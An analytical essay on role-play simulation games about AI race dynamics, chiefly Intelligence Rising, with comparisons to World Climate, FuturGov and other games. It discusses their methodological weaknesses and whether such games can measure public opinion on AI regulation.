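*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. Teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep moves secret from everyone but the facilitator.

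In each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions, which it can word however it likes. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances lead to which others. Each team has a budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military) and cyber power.

If the American team used an action to require a licence for training the largest models, the facilitator would decide whether the law got through Congress and how well it worked, perhaps with a roll of the dice. New AI products bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce global stability unless a team deals with them. At the top of the technology tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but they can all lose together, and a dice roll usually decides whether the transformative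 AI is safe.

Few players of Intelligence Rising are ordinary members of the public. In the briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers tell players they are there because of their "unique background in the development or regulation of AI technologies". Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Groups such as AI companies, think tanks and university courses arranged 38 of them, usually with 8 to 12 players. The other five took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risks. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

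### What the facilitators remember

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies almost always raced one another when all research was public. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement. The best outcomes came from building trust early and agreeing on strict ways to verify compliance.

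These patterns come from the memories of three facilitators. After each game, the facilitator could fill in a form describing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. For the study, a colleague who had not run any games gave each facilitator their own forms to reread. The three facilitators then separately listed their answers to three broad questions and worked together to sort the answers into groups.

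This is a sensible way to organise memories, but it cannot replace missing records. A dramatic betrayal is easier to remember three years later than a treaty that held. The paper also mostly uses words such as "often" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether teams broke three agreements out of four or nine out of ten. Someone other than the facilitator could fill in the form after every game, which would take little effort and give future studies data to count.

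Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about these weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper. They acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their recollections are not independent.

### When the rules supply the finding

Some of the patterns could come from the game's rules. In the games studied, governments were slow to regulate and short of ideas, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The technology tree also showed companies what they could build, while governments had to invent policies from scratch. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into governing advanced AI, but the study leaves out the games that used it. Comparing the two versions could show whether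 governments do better when they also have a list of options.

The finding on broken agreements has a similar problem. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply or try to cheat, which could suggest cheating to players who had not considered it. Likewise, the facilitators found that China nationalised its companies more easily than the United States did, but they had sometimes required American players to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts.

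According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the project's simulations validate growing alarm about runaway competition. The simulations would be stronger evidence if people who doubted that danger had designed their own game and seen the same pattern. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves want other teams to develop and run such games.

The game is more useful for finding out how people reason than for measuring public opinion. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, notes that surveys show what people think but not why, and that most ways of exploring the future leave the audience passive. In the game, a facilitator can hear a team argue about whether to trust a treaty and what would make them trust it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as primarily educational, so it can succeed on its own terms even if its results reveal little about public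 opinion.

### The licensing supporter who lobbies against licences

The briefing instructs players to "try to embody the character and act as they may act". Suppose a player who favours strict licensing plays the head of Alphabet. The American government proposes a licence, and the player lobbies against it because the delay would help Tencent. This move shows what the player thinks an Alphabet boss would do under these rules, but not whether the player still wants licences.

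Something like this seems to have happened in the real games. In almost all of them, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players had backgrounds that made them aware of those concerns. A team's decision to deploy is therefore poor evidence that its players oppose delaying AI for safety in real life.

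The moves may not even be good forecasts of what real leaders would do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. Most players were from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. Players tended to portray China as more consistent than the United States in reducing extreme risks, but it is unclear whether this is accurate or reflects how Western players imagine China.

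### Recovering the player's own view

Organisers could separate the effect of players' roles from their own opinions by rotating the roles. For example, 100 people could answer a private questionnaire about licences, then play twice, once as a minister and once as head of an AI company.

| Private opinion | Players | Backed the licence as minister | Backed the licence as company head |
|---|---|---|---|
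| In favour | 80 | 72 | 16 |
| Against | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 18 |

Of the 200 moves, 52% support the licence, while 80% of the players favour it in the questionnaire. Changing role shifts support by 68 percentage points. Within a role, people who favour licences are only 10 to 20 points more likely to back one than people who oppose them. Rotating the roles therefore shows how strongly a role affects the moves, but averaging the moves does not recover the players' opinions, which only the questionnaire measures. With more company roles in the game, the average would be even lower.

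A second questionnaire after the game should tell players to drop their roles and answer as themselves. Players should complete it before the debrief, the discussion that follows a game, so that the facilitator or a persuasive player can't influence their answers. The debrief can then explore players' reasons, including why someone who wants licences opposed one during the game.

If organisers assign roles at random, they can also check whether playing a role changes a person's own views. Suppose support for licences starts at 60% among both the people playing ministers and those playing company heads, and ends at 70% among the ministers and 55% among the company heads. Part of the change must then come from the role. Organisers would still need an ordinary control group, and a second one that only reads the background material would show what the game adds to the reading.

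### Does playing a role inform people?

Some of the best evidence that role-play teaches people comes from World Climate, a game in which players act as delegates to United Nations climate talks. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, studied 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 participants. Each session lasted 90 minutes to three hours. After the facilitator's short talk, six delegations negotiated emissions cuts and entered them into a computer model called C-ROADS, which immediately showed the expected warming. In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always fell short of the target, so the delegates negotiated again.

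The table shows average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, for the players who completed both questionnaires.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that humans cause climate change | 74 | 85 |
| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere | 33 | 50 |
| Sense of urgency | 74 | 79 |
| Intent to act | 81 | 85 |

People who had to attend as part of an unrelated course improved about as much as those who chose to attend, so self-selection does not seem to explain the gains. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets also gained at least as much as other participants.

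However, the study had no control group. The facilitator's talk alone might have produced much of the gain in knowledge, and the first questionnaire may have alerted people to what they were supposed to learn. Only 42% of participants gave usable answers to both questionnaires. Those who completed the second had started with a higher average intent to act than those who did not.

A control group would also help explain why some people changed more than others. Among people who started with the lowest intent to act, the average rose from 61 to 72, while among those who started highest it fell from 97 to 95. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute the difference to a ceiling effect, since people near the top of the scale had little room to rise. Regression to the mean, which complicated the German results of the Meta forum, would produce the same pattern, though it would not explain why the overall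 average rose.

People's intent to act rose with their feelings of urgency and hope, but not with their knowledge. This matters when a game is used to measure considered opinion, because a frightening game about AI could increase support for licences without helping players understand them. However, players who came to feel more urgency also learned more about the effects of climate change. The study did not record whether people later acted as they intended.

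### One model, one lesson

C-ROADS steers everyone in World Climate towards the same conclusion, that countries need to cut emissions much more. This is defensible because the model closely reproduces past climate data and the projections of larger models. Players can also change its assumptions, such as how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, and see how the results change.

Nobody has a comparably tested model of how a licence would affect the risk of an AI disaster, so the designers of an AI game have to make up the odds. If they decide that a licence cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, players will see licences work in the game and may come to favour them, having learned only what the designers believed.

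Intelligence Rising's designers deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than they expected in reality, so that players would conclude it might come sooner than they had thought. That pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate. But CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin worked on the game, states on its *Intelligence Rising* page that one of the game's purposes is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". A game that succeeds in this changes the opinions a researcher would want to measure. Designers could at least publish the odds, let players adjust them, and run a second version with odds chosen by someone who disagrees.

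### Newer games, and where the public comes in

Recent role-plays have mostly involved professionals. Google DeepMind helped design Science 2030, a game about AI's effect on science, with Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising. Brammer, Vora and colleagues argue in *Science 2030* that forecasts and written scenarios, unlike games, do not force people to deal with the messiness of human decisions. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), a 40-minute session in June 2026, was billed as a showcase of the game and a live exercise in which the audience would look for emerging risks and opportunities. Festival-goers could contribute ideas that way, but they were not a sample of the public. Google DeepMind also develops AI for science, so the advice to have sponsored games reviewed independently applies here too.

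*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, draws on 26 games about economic disruption caused by AI. It collects the measures participants thought necessary for a period when the economy, social legitimacy and control of the technology might all collapse. Someone could support emergency powers in that situation but oppose them today.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that AI companies also play war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. Such a game may help a company plan for public anger, but the company cannot learn from it what rules the public wants.

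The Amsterdam megagame on AI and ethics was more open. In Bouwer's *Piloting the Megagame at Society 5.0 Festival*, two teams played AI companies and two played nations with problems that AI might solve. Players also had personal goals that could conflict with their team's. The pilot lasted only 50 minutes, and ten people, three of them observers, filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Seven said they could name two uses of AI to solve social problems, though some already could before the game. One player enjoyed playing "the bad guy" because it showed them how easy it was to argue for innovation without thinking about the downsides.

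FuturGov, a board game from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, comes closest to asking citizens about rules, although its subject is the future of government rather than AI. In *Playable Policy Design*, Vesnic-Alujevic and Rosa explain that each player picks one of two roles and tries to become the most influential person in an imagined 2030. Players accept, reject or amend four draft policies. They earn extra points for amendments and for working together, so players who amend every draft may be trying to score points rather than expressing their views.

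| Game | Who took part | General public? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people working in AI or training to, and students | Rarely |
| Science 2030 at SXSW London | Festival audience, invited to join an exercise | Partly, but self-selected |
| Amsterdam megagame pilot | Visitors to a festival for creative professionals, students and teachers | Partly, but self-selected |
| FuturGov test sessions | Officials, researchers, campaigners, business people and students | Designed for citizens, but tested mainly on these groups |

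FuturGov's testers used a design similar to one described above. In May 2019, a lecturer had students fill in an anonymous survey about their politics and their trust in institutions and technology before they played. Vesnic-Alujevic and Rosa compared the answers with the game's outcome and concluded that the game could be used to study opinions. However, they give no figures, and the students had been playing roles. They also mention that tables playing the same scenario with the same drafts usually reach different decisions. A government that watched only one table could therefore easily mistake that group's bargain for a wider preference.

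None of Intelligence Rising's four teams represents the public. American voters are represented by an election every second turn, which the facilitator decides with a dice roll after considering events such as unrest over unemployment. After the Amsterdam pilot, someone suggested adding a "public", "activist" or "watchdog" role. This would give companies and governments someone to answer to, but the player would still be guessing what the public wants.
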